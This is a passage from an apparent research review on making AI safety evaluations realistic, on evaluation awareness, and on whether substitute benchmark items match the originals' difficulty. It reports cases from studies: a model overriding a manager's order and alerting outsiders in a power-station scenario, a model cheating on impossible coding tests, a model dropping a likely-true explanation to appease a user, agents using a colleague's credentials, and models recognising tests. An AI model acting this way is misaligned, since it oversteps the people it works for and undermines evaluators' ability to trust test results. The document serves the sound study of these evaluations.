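Circularity is also a risk, because copies of the tested model helped write the scenarios and then judged them. The refined scenarios might merely have suited that model's preferences. To check this on coding scenarios, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge Opus 4.8's transcripts and Opus 4.8 judge GPT-5.5's. The win rates changed, but both judges still preferred the refined transcripts to the standard ones.

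A related experiment shows that scoring a transcript with the same comparisons that selected it can inflate the result. The researchers let the auditing model try several versions of each scenario with Sonnet 4.6 and kept the most realistic. These versions had a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to select them, but 17.6% on comparisons held back for scoring. Haimes and colleagues' repeated use of BERT carries the same risk.

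### How more realistic scenarios changed the test

The refined scenarios also followed the researchers' written instructions less closely. Judge models rated how closely each scenario did so on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other three models. The win rate still rose on scenarios that followed their instructions about as well as before, so the looser match to instructions doesn't explain the gain in realism.

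Most of GPT-5.5's drift came from the criticism it gave when a copy of it advised the auditing model. Its comments mentioned the specific scenario's purpose about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. An adviser that overlooks the purpose will tend to recommend removing whatever looks artificial, including the temptation, which is often the most artificial part.

The tests became longer and slower to reach the point. The share of GPT-5.5's tests that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%. Harmful intentions became less obvious, and the simulated users put less pressure on the model. These changes were similar for all the models the researchers examined closely, but their effects on behaviour differed. Judges saw more concerning behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less from GPT-5.5.

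In one scenario, the model monitors emissions at a power station. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 found that the company was under-reporting its emissions. Managers told it to stand down, and it then learned that a false report was due within the hour. It overrode the order and sent an alert outside the company. In the refined version, emissions were within the permitted limit, nobody ordered it to do anything and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the decision to management. This was less drastic, but the refined version had removed the conditions that led to the drastic action.

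Sonnet 4.6 changed in the opposite direction. In the standard version of a scenario about nutrition, the user repeated a dozen myths and added insults, and the model corrected every myth. In the refined version, a sympathetic user objected once that the model's explanation felt unfair, and the model dropped the explanation most likely to be true. The refined scenario revealed a weakness the cruder one had missed. But it also gave the model a different problem, so we can't tell from the two results how much Sonnet's suspicion of a test had been affecting its behaviour.

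Checking that a scenario follows its instruction doesn't solve this. Even in the 92 GPT-5.5 tests that scored at least 8 out of 10 for following the instruction, concerning behaviour fell by about as much as it did overall. An instruction may require evidence of wrongdoing without specifying how serious it should be, and both versions of the power station scenario contain such evidence. To compare behaviour before and after refinement, the evaluator has to keep both the topic and the strength of the temptation fixed.

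### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start with a real coding session instead of a simulated one. They cut it partway through and have an auditing model write the next few user messages and the results of the tested model's commands. The continuation gives the tested model a chance to do more than the user asked, such as editing files when the user has only asked a question.

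The researchers checked realism by comparing 90 of these tests with 30 other real sessions, using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. They also compared the uncut source sessions with the same 30. The win rate was 42% for the tests, 43% for their sources, and 29% for scenarios that the auditing model built from scratch.

The tests' 42% is a little below 50%, but real sessions from this collection did hardly any better, so the source sessions are a useful baseline. The 95% interval for the difference between the tests and their sources runs from 4.0 points lower to 1.5 points higher, which rules out a drop of more than about 4 points with this judge.

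The interval is based on ten sessions and not on 90 tests, and rightly so. Each session was the source of nine tests, and differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. With a correlation of 0.92 within each group of nine, the formula for repeated answers gives

90 / [1 + (9 − 1) × 0.92] ≈ 11,

so the 90 tests are worth about 11 independent ones. If the researchers had treated them as 90, the interval for the tests' average win rate would have been almost three times too narrow.

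Lim and Neo conclude that the judge can't reliably distinguish the continuations from their sources, but the judge never compared the two directly. Two sets can have the same win rate against a third and still be easy to tell apart, as the contradictory rankings for Opus 4.7 suggest. Much of each transcript was real text, which may have masked flaws in the generated part. A stricter test would show the judge the same opening twice, once with the real continuation and once with the generated one.

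Kissane and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how well they detect tests, so a stronger judge than DeepSeek V4 Flash might have found a difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash also wrote the continuations, and one of the three tested models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is from the same family. DeepSeek V4 Pro's tests scored about 3 points below their sources, while the other two models' tests scored about the same as theirs. Lim and Neo suspect a family effect, though with ten sessions the gap could be chance.

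Realism also had a drawback here. In one scenario, the tested model was supposed to come across a colleague's login details and decide whether to use them. In some runs it never ran a command that would have revealed them, and the auditing model didn't make it do so. The tested models used the details in only 1% to 6% of runs, but that figure counts runs in which they never saw the details as good behaviour.

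### Being able to tell, noticing and acting

Evaluation awareness can mean recognising a test when asked, noticing one without prompting, or behaving differently as a result. The realism win rate measures only the first. The judge is told that one of the two transcripts is a test, information that a model in the middle of a conversation doesn't have.

A model in use also processes one conversation at a time. Suppose Opus 4.8 could use the same clues on single transcripts and flagged only 1% of real conversations as tests. It would then flag 72% of the standard scenarios (d′ of 2.9) and 41% of the refined ones (d′ of 2.1). If the refined scenarios matched real use, it would be expected to flag only 1% of them.

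The usual way to measure unprompted noticing is to count how often a model mentions, in its answers or visible reasoning, that it might be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues call this a lower bound on evaluation awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. They consider the win rate closer to an upper bound. The two can be far apart. In one experiment with Opus 4.7, refinement reduced the average score for voiced suspicion from 19% of the maximum to less than 1%, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, meaning the model could still identify the test in 89% of pairs.

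Judge models usually score voiced suspicion too, and weak ones do it badly. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts by hand for voiced suspicion. The average score from two strong judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correlated at 0.80 with those ratings. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.16 when it scored all of Petri's qualities at once and at 0.25 when it scored voiced suspicion alone. The researchers didn't check the realism judgements against human ratings in this way.

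Comparing tests with real use also matters here. Lim and Neo's scanner found possible suspicion in 5 of 900 tests and 1 of 100 real sessions, so there was no sign that the tests prompted more suspicion than real use did. These figures don't cover suspicion that the models didn't express.

A low rate of voiced suspicion is also harder to interpret when a model's reasoning is hidden. In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the judges could always read Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, but they saw only summaries of Opus 4.8's and sometimes saw no reasoning from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 rarely voiced suspicion even in the standard scenarios, and the missing reasoning may partly explain this.

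A model that says it suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that suspicion. Checking this requires comparing its behaviour when it does and doesn't suspect a test. Kissane and colleagues came close with their coding scenarios, which kept the same impossible test and instruction not to edit it but made the surroundings more realistic. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in both versions, with no significant difference. But with 50 runs of each version, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points if the model cheated in around half the runs. The more realistic version also had a win rate of only 32.8%, so the model may still have suspected it was being tested in many runs.

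## Why items that look alike can give different scores

Substitutes that pass a discrimination test can still be easier or harder for models than the originals, and substitutes that fail one can give the same scores. Studies of AI-written questions, templates and questionnaires provide evidence of both.

### What has to match

The most obvious requirement is equal difficulty. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure ability, usually express difficulty as the share of test takers who answer an item correctly, so a higher figure means an easier item. Pradhan Newar, Shindler and Poulsen (2026), in *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm*, treat 0.2 to 0.8 as the ideal range for a test they wrote for computer science students. Items outside that range do little to distinguish test takers, because nearly everyone gets the same result.

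Substitutes should also match the originals in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. This property is called item discrimination, but it is unrelated to discrimination tests, so "separating power" is a clearer name here. The usual measure is the correlation between success on the item and the score on the whole test. Pradhan Newar and colleagues accept values above 0.2. In the first version of their test, five of the 30 questions had negative values, which means that students with higher overall scores were less likely to get them right.

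The substitutes also should not favour particular models. Two models of equal ability should have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever company made them. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's "family advantage" as its average score on questions by models from the same company minus its average score on questions by other companies' models.

An item response curve combines difficulty and separating power. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ (theta) answers an item correctly:

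P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The slope *a* determines how quickly that chance rises with ability, and therefore how well the item separates models of different ability.

Suppose an original and its substitute both have a difficulty of 0, but the original has a slope of 1.5 and the substitute a slope of 0.5. A model of average ability (θ = 0) gets each right half the time. A strong model (θ = 2) gets the original right 95% of the time and the substitute 73% of the time. A weak model (θ = −2) gets the original right 5% of the time and the substitute 27% of the time. The average score across the three models is the same on both items, so an evaluator who compared only averages would miss that the gap between the strong and weak models shrinks from 91 points to 46.

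### Machine-written questions that experts approved

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) describes using GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. The researchers repeatedly revised their instructions to GPT-4-Turbo, checking 16 outputs at a time, until 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions in a larger sample followed the original tests' guidelines.

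Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared generated questions with human-written ones and said which met the guidelines better. For DROP, the judges called the two equally good in 53% of comparisons, preferred the generated question in 25% and preferred the human-written one in 19%. For CondaQA, preferences were almost evenly divided.

Five models then answered both versions of each test. The table shows their accuracy on CondaQA and their DROP scores, which include credit for partly correct answers.

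| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones. Leakage can't explain this, because the human-written questions were the public ones, and a leak would have raised the scores on those. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the generated questions, but its gain was only the third largest, so there is no clear sign that writing them gave it an advantage.

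The five models kept the same order on DROP, so the easier version would have been enough to rank them. But on CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones even for ranking, but their samples were small. Llama fell from first to last on a stricter CondaQA measure, which required a model to answer the same question correctly for four variants of a passage. The percentages come from only 43 human and 44 generated sets, though, and chance alone would produce a drop that large in about one comparison out of six.

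Question selection explains part of the DROP result. DROP's creators accepted only questions that an earlier model could not answer, and Gill and colleagues did not repeat that step. They also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people agreed on its answer, which probably removed some hard ones. A judge reading the finished questions would not have seen any of this.

However, the judges compared quality and did not try to guess who had written what. The human-written CondaQA questions tended to be significantly longer, so a discrimination test might have detected a difference. The study shows that expert approval doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, which is slightly weaker than showing that indistinguishable items can differ in difficulty.

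### Exam questions by teachers and by AI

Several studies of student exams recorded both whether readers could tell if a person or an AI wrote a question and how students performed on it. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), Witsken, Crk and Gultepe took 32 questions by a university instructor and used ChatGPT to write alternatives to 24 of them. The instructor checked each alternative, often rejecting several before finding an acceptable one, and students then received one version or the other at random. The students also rated how likely it was that a person had written each question.

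The ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of question (p = 0.31), but in one comparison students answered 83% of the instructor's questions correctly and only 74% of ChatGPT's. This is close to a direct counterexample to the idea that items which can't be told apart are equally difficult. However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that students saw no difference. The analysis of scores also seems to have treated every answer as independent, although there were only 24 alternatives, so a few unusually hard ones could have produced much of the gap.

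Two sets of questions can also be similar in difficulty but differ in separating power. *Large Language Models in Medical Education* describes an experiment where 161 students took a practice exam with 25 human questions and 21 by ChatGPT. The students identified the source correctly 57% of the time, a little better than guessing. The two sets did not differ significantly in difficulty, but the average separating power was 0.36 for the human questions and 0.24 for ChatGPT's. If all the questions measure one ability, an exam made of questions like ChatGPT's would need roughly twice as many to rank students as reliably.

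*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* reports the same pattern, with averages of 0.18 for questions by doctors who teach and 0.09 for AI-assisted questions. Participants got 70% of the teachers' questions right and 64% of the AI-assisted ones. This difference was not significant, but the sets may still differ in difficulty, because the 95% interval runs from 19 points lower to 6 points higher on the AI-assisted questions. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, a study of 159 students, the averages were 0.29 for human questions and 0.19 for AI ones, and three of the AI questions had negative values.

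University lecturers seem not to notice the weaknesses of AI-written exam questions. In *Looks good on paper*, 109 lecturers chose questions for a mock exam, and 45% of their picks were written by an AI model. The paper's full title describes AI-written exams as "psychometrically weaker" than human ones.

Studies differ on how the separating power of AI questions compares with that of human-written ones. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that AI questions were much easier than human ones but had similar separating power. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), a large field study, 36% of AI questions had high or very high separating power, compared with 21% of questions from standardised tests. A meta-analysis, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, found no significant difference between ChatGPT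 3.5 and human authors, but it could combine only two studies and rated the certainty of the result as very low.

AI questions therefore aren't always worse at separating strong students from weak ones, but readers can't be relied on to notice when they are. How well a question separates students depends on which of them get it wrong, and readers see only the question. These results also come from students, and a question that separates students well may not separate models well.

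### When only the numbers change

Templates let an evaluator change a question while keeping nearly all of its text. In 2024, Apple researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *GSM-Symbolic* that most models did worse on the new versions. For example, Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0% on the originals, 83.1% when only the numbers changed and 79.1% when both names and numbers changed. One explanation the researchers suggested is that the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from that data.

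Some of the new versions may have been harder than the originals. The paper illustrates its method with a question about a child's toys, in which the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template for that question allows only totals of 100 or more and answers of 85 or more, so every version has a larger total and a larger answer than the original. Models of that period made more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers.

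In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that numbers were larger across the whole dataset. They also retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows each template its own baseline difficulty. The difference in scores was significant for only eight, and for four of these it stopped being significant once they accounted for number size. When they asked the eight models to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, number size no longer had a significant effect.

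This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite. A non-significant drop in 12 models doesn't show that the versions were equally hard for them, particularly with only 100 templates. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop except patterns learned from the training data.

Adding a sentence to a question can affect scores more than changing its numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted statements that were supposed to be irrelevant, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this with 945 new questions, because the original ones were not public, and found a similar drop. However, GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the added statements as truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and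 Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no loss.

Scores probably dropped because many of the added statements made the correct answer debatable. Two AI reviewers often disagreed about which statements were irrelevant, but the drop disappeared when either one did the filtering. However, AI reviewers may tend to keep the statements that AI models most easily ignore.

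Faulty items might also separate models less well. Zheng and colleagues had several models write test questions and found that the models with more rejected questions tended to write questions with lower separating power (a correlation of −0.62). But the correlation is based on six models' averages, and chance would produce one at least as strong about one time in five.

### Reworded questionnaires

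A questionnaire has no right answers, which makes it more like a safety test than a maths test. A statement's difficulty is how reluctant people are to agree with it. Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, had ChatGPT reword the 18 statements of the Body Awareness Questionnaire, which asks people how closely they notice changes in their bodies. They also had it write 18 new statements from a short description of the topic. They randomly assigned 178 people to the original (56), the reworded version (57) or the new version (65).

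People's answers to different statements were about equally consistent with each other in all three versions. But the answers to the new version seemed to reflect two underlying traits, while the original measured one. The statements also had a different order of difficulty in the reworded version. Statement 1 was the easiest to agree with in the original but only the eleventh easiest after rewording, while statement 2 went from fifth easiest to hardest. Across all 18 statements, the two orders have a correlation of about 0.56.

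Angelelli and colleagues see this as a sign that items with similar wording can have different measurement properties. They may be right, but with fewer than 60 people per version, the difficulty estimates are rough. If two groups of that size had both answered the original, the order of difficulty would also have differed somewhat between them. The study doesn't include that comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the reordering the new wording caused.

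*Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023) used a language model to vary the wording of a depression questionnaire so that people who answered it repeatedly wouldn't get bored. Despite the new wording, the items behaved very consistently across versions, and scores on every version had a correlation of at least 0.80 with a separate depression scale.

### Visible differences that don't affect scores

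The depression items looked different from the originals but measured the same thing. Judges in a discrimination test would easily have told them apart, and an evaluator who required the items to pass that test would have rejected a sound substitute.

Changing names can also make substitutes easy to identify with little effect on average scores. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in their templates, including those of places, foods and currencies, the average scores of the six models they show stayed within 3 points of the originals. But if every substitute happened to use rupees, judges would soon learn to identify them all.

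This evidence for equal scores has a weakness, because changing a name doesn't change the answer. A model that had memorised the answer to the toy question could still reply "14" when the child's aunt has a new name. So the scores might have stayed level partly because the new versions were still contaminated.

In *Can students identify AI?*, fifth-year medical students in Germany could tell AI-generated questions from national licensing exam questions more often than chance would predict, but the researchers found no difference in difficulty between the two sets. The study used only 29 AI-generated questions and 30 exam questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

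Changing an item's format is riskier than changing a name. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests with the same format sometimes ranked models more similarly than tests of the same concept did. Among safety tests, even those supposed to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones might therefore change the ranking, although TruthfulQA's creators reported very similar scores from its old and new multiple-choice formats.

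When substitutes fail a discrimination test, the next step depends on what the judges noticed. If they noticed that an item used rupees, the evaluator can easily change the currency. If they noticed something hard to change, such as the date of the events in a question, the evaluator has to find out whether it affects scores.

### Testing score equivalence directly

The direct way to find out is to give both sets to models that have seen neither. Models older than the original test are usually too weak for this, as the example of the primary school pupil showed. Suppose an original item has a difficulty of 1 and its substitute a difficulty of 2, and both have item response curves with a slope of 1.5. A model with an ability of 1.5 would get the original right 68% of the time and the substitute 32% of the time. A model with an ability of −2 would get them right about 1% and 0.2% of the time,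 so the same difference in difficulty would change its score by less than one percentage point.

Newer models with public training data are a better choice because the evaluator can search the data for the original items, although a search may miss paraphrases. The evaluator could also train a model on data with those items removed, but a model they can afford to train for this purpose will probably be weaker than the best current ones.

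If each substitute has its own original, the evaluator should compare results item by item as well as on average. Ten substitutes that are too easy and ten that are too hard can cancel out in the average and still change which models do well. Some disagreement between a substitute and its original is normal, since a model may answer the same question differently on two attempts. The evaluator can run the originals twice and use the disagreement between the two runs as a baseline.

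A non-significant difference in average scores is again not enough to show equivalence. The evaluator needs two one-sided tests, as in a 2-AFC test for similarity. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points. One test has the null hypothesis that models score at least 3 points lower on the substitutes, and the other that they score at least 3 points higher. If the evaluator rejects both at the 5% level, the average scores are equivalent within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3 gives the same result.

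Suppose a clean model gets 80% right on both sets. If the sets contain unrelated questions, the number needed in each set for 80% power is

n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 3,000.

The 1.64 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.28 comes from the power. It is larger than the 0.84 in the earlier formula because the substitutes must pass both tests, so the 20% risk of failure is split between them. If the substitutes are really 1 point harder, which is well within the margin, the evaluator needs about 4,900 questions in each set.

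Few tests are that large. GSM1k has 1,205 problems and GSM8K's test set has 1,319. For a clean model that scores about 80%, the 90% interval would be the observed difference plus or minus 2.6 points, so the sets could pass only if that difference was less than 0.4 points. Even perfectly matched sets would pass less than one time in five.

Paired versions reduce the number, because a model that can solve the original can usually solve its rewrite too. Luck in the choice of questions then affects both scores alike. What matters is *D*, the share of pairs in which the model gets exactly one of the two right:

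n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × D / 0.03².

For unrelated questions, the model gets exactly one right in 32% of pairs (*D* = 32%), and the formula gives the same 3,000. The evaluator needs about 1,900 pairs if *D* is 20%, and about 950 if it is 10%.

Generating many versions of a few originals doesn't have the same benefit. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions but only 100 templates, and a model that fails one version of a template is likely to fail others. Both re-examinations of GSM-Symbolic therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single questions.

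Checking separating power takes even more data. Suppose one clean model scores 80% and another 60%, and the evaluator wants to show that this 20-point gap is the same on both sets, within 3 points. This would take about 7,600 questions in each set if the two models' errors were unrelated. Models tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the number needed.

### A gap with two explanations

Evaluators often write substitutes in order to measure leakage, and this creates a circular problem. For any model, the observed gap in scores has two parts:

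score on originals − score on substitutes = inflation from leakage + extra difficulty of the substitutes.

To work out the inflation from the observed gap, the evaluator needs to know how much harder the substitutes are. The evaluator could measure this on clean models of similar strength, if there were any. Without that measurement, the evaluator might attribute the whole gap to leakage by assuming that the substitutes are equally difficult, or to harder questions by assuming that the model is clean.

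Choosing clean models by their scores can hide a difference in difficulty between the original and substitute items. An evaluator might call models clean because they score equally well on both sets, then use them as evidence that the sets are equally difficult. But a model whose score on the original items is inflated by 5 points would also score equally well on both if the substitutes were 5 points easier.

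*GSM-SEM* (2026) tested models on variants of GSM8K questions that differed from the originals in meaning as well as wording. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 2.8% on the full set of variants and by 12.2% on those that passed the strictest filter, and Grok 3's fell by 1.1% and 14.0%. The larger drops are hard to interpret because the filter may have selected harder questions, or questions so far from the originals that memory no longer helped.

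Memory seems to help gradually less as the text changes. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with public training data on reading passages that had been revised to different degrees since the models saw them. On one test, average accuracy was over 30% lower for the least similar passages than for the most similar ones, although the passages still contained the information needed to answer. Similarly, when Pradhan Newar and colleagues reworded a problem that students had seen in class, the new version was still too easy for them. Having seen the original item can therefore also raise the score on a close rewrite, and the gap between the two scores will then understate how much the original score was inflated.

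The equation does set an upper limit on the substitutes' extra difficulty. If the substitutes haven't leaked, leakage can only raise a model's score on the originals, so the extra difficulty for that model can't exceed the gap. The strongest models' scores on GSM1k were therefore good evidence that it was not much harder for them, whether or not they had seen GSM8K. For the five models that scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions, those questions were at least that much easier.

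This limit applies only to the model that shows the gap. A strong model may handle large numbers easily while a weak one makes mistakes with them, so a small gap for the strong model doesn't prove that a weak model's gap comes from leakage. An evaluator who tests 20 models and picks the smallest gap will also tend to pick one that is small by chance.

### Whether judges can settle the question

A discrimination test seems to offer a way to tell leakage from a difference in difficulty, because it doesn't use the models' scores. If human judges who have never read the original test compare the original and substitute items, leakage can't influence their answers. The evaluator can run the test before any model has answered a question. A pass would be independent evidence that the substitutes are no harder, so any gap in scores would be more likely to come from leakage.

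The argument is right that the evidence is independent of leakage, but such evidence can still have little to do with difficulty. For a pass to be informative, judges must notice harder sets more often than sets that differ only in harmless ways.

Suppose that 40% of substitute sets are noticeably harder than their originals. Judges detect a difference in 90% of the harder sets and in 20% of the others, where the reason is harmless, such as the use of rupees. Only about 8% of the sets that pass will then be harder, so a pass is strong evidence that a set is not harder. If judges detect a difference in only half of the harder sets, about 29% of those that pass will be harder, and the evaluator learns little from a pass. If they detect a difference in 20% of both kinds, 40% of the sets that pass will be harder, the same share as before the test.

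Nobody seems to have measured these rates. Measuring them would require many sets of substitutes, each with both a discrimination test and scores from clean models. The existing cases suggest that the rates depend on what makes the substitutes harder or easier. A careful reader can see an extra reasoning step or an unfamiliar topic, so judges would probably notice a set full of them. They are less likely to notice slightly larger numbers or wrong options that tempt nobody. The students who took ChatGPT's questions gave no sign of recognising them, even though they got more of them wrong.

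In a 2-AFC test, judges could see an original and a substitute and say which is harder, instead of judging their origin. This also doesn't use the models' scores, and harmless differences such as names don't count. Like difficulty ratings, the result depends on people knowing what is hard for models. The evaluator can check whether the judges know this by having them compare questions whose difficulty for clean models is known.

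An evaluator can also compare the two sets on features known to affect difficulty, such as the number of steps and the size of the numbers. These measurements are as independent of leakage as the judges' answers, and cheaper, but they have to cover the whole distribution. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked at the numbers in GSM-Symbolic and concluded that their range had not increased significantly. Długosz and colleagues found the shift by comparing every whole number in the two sets.
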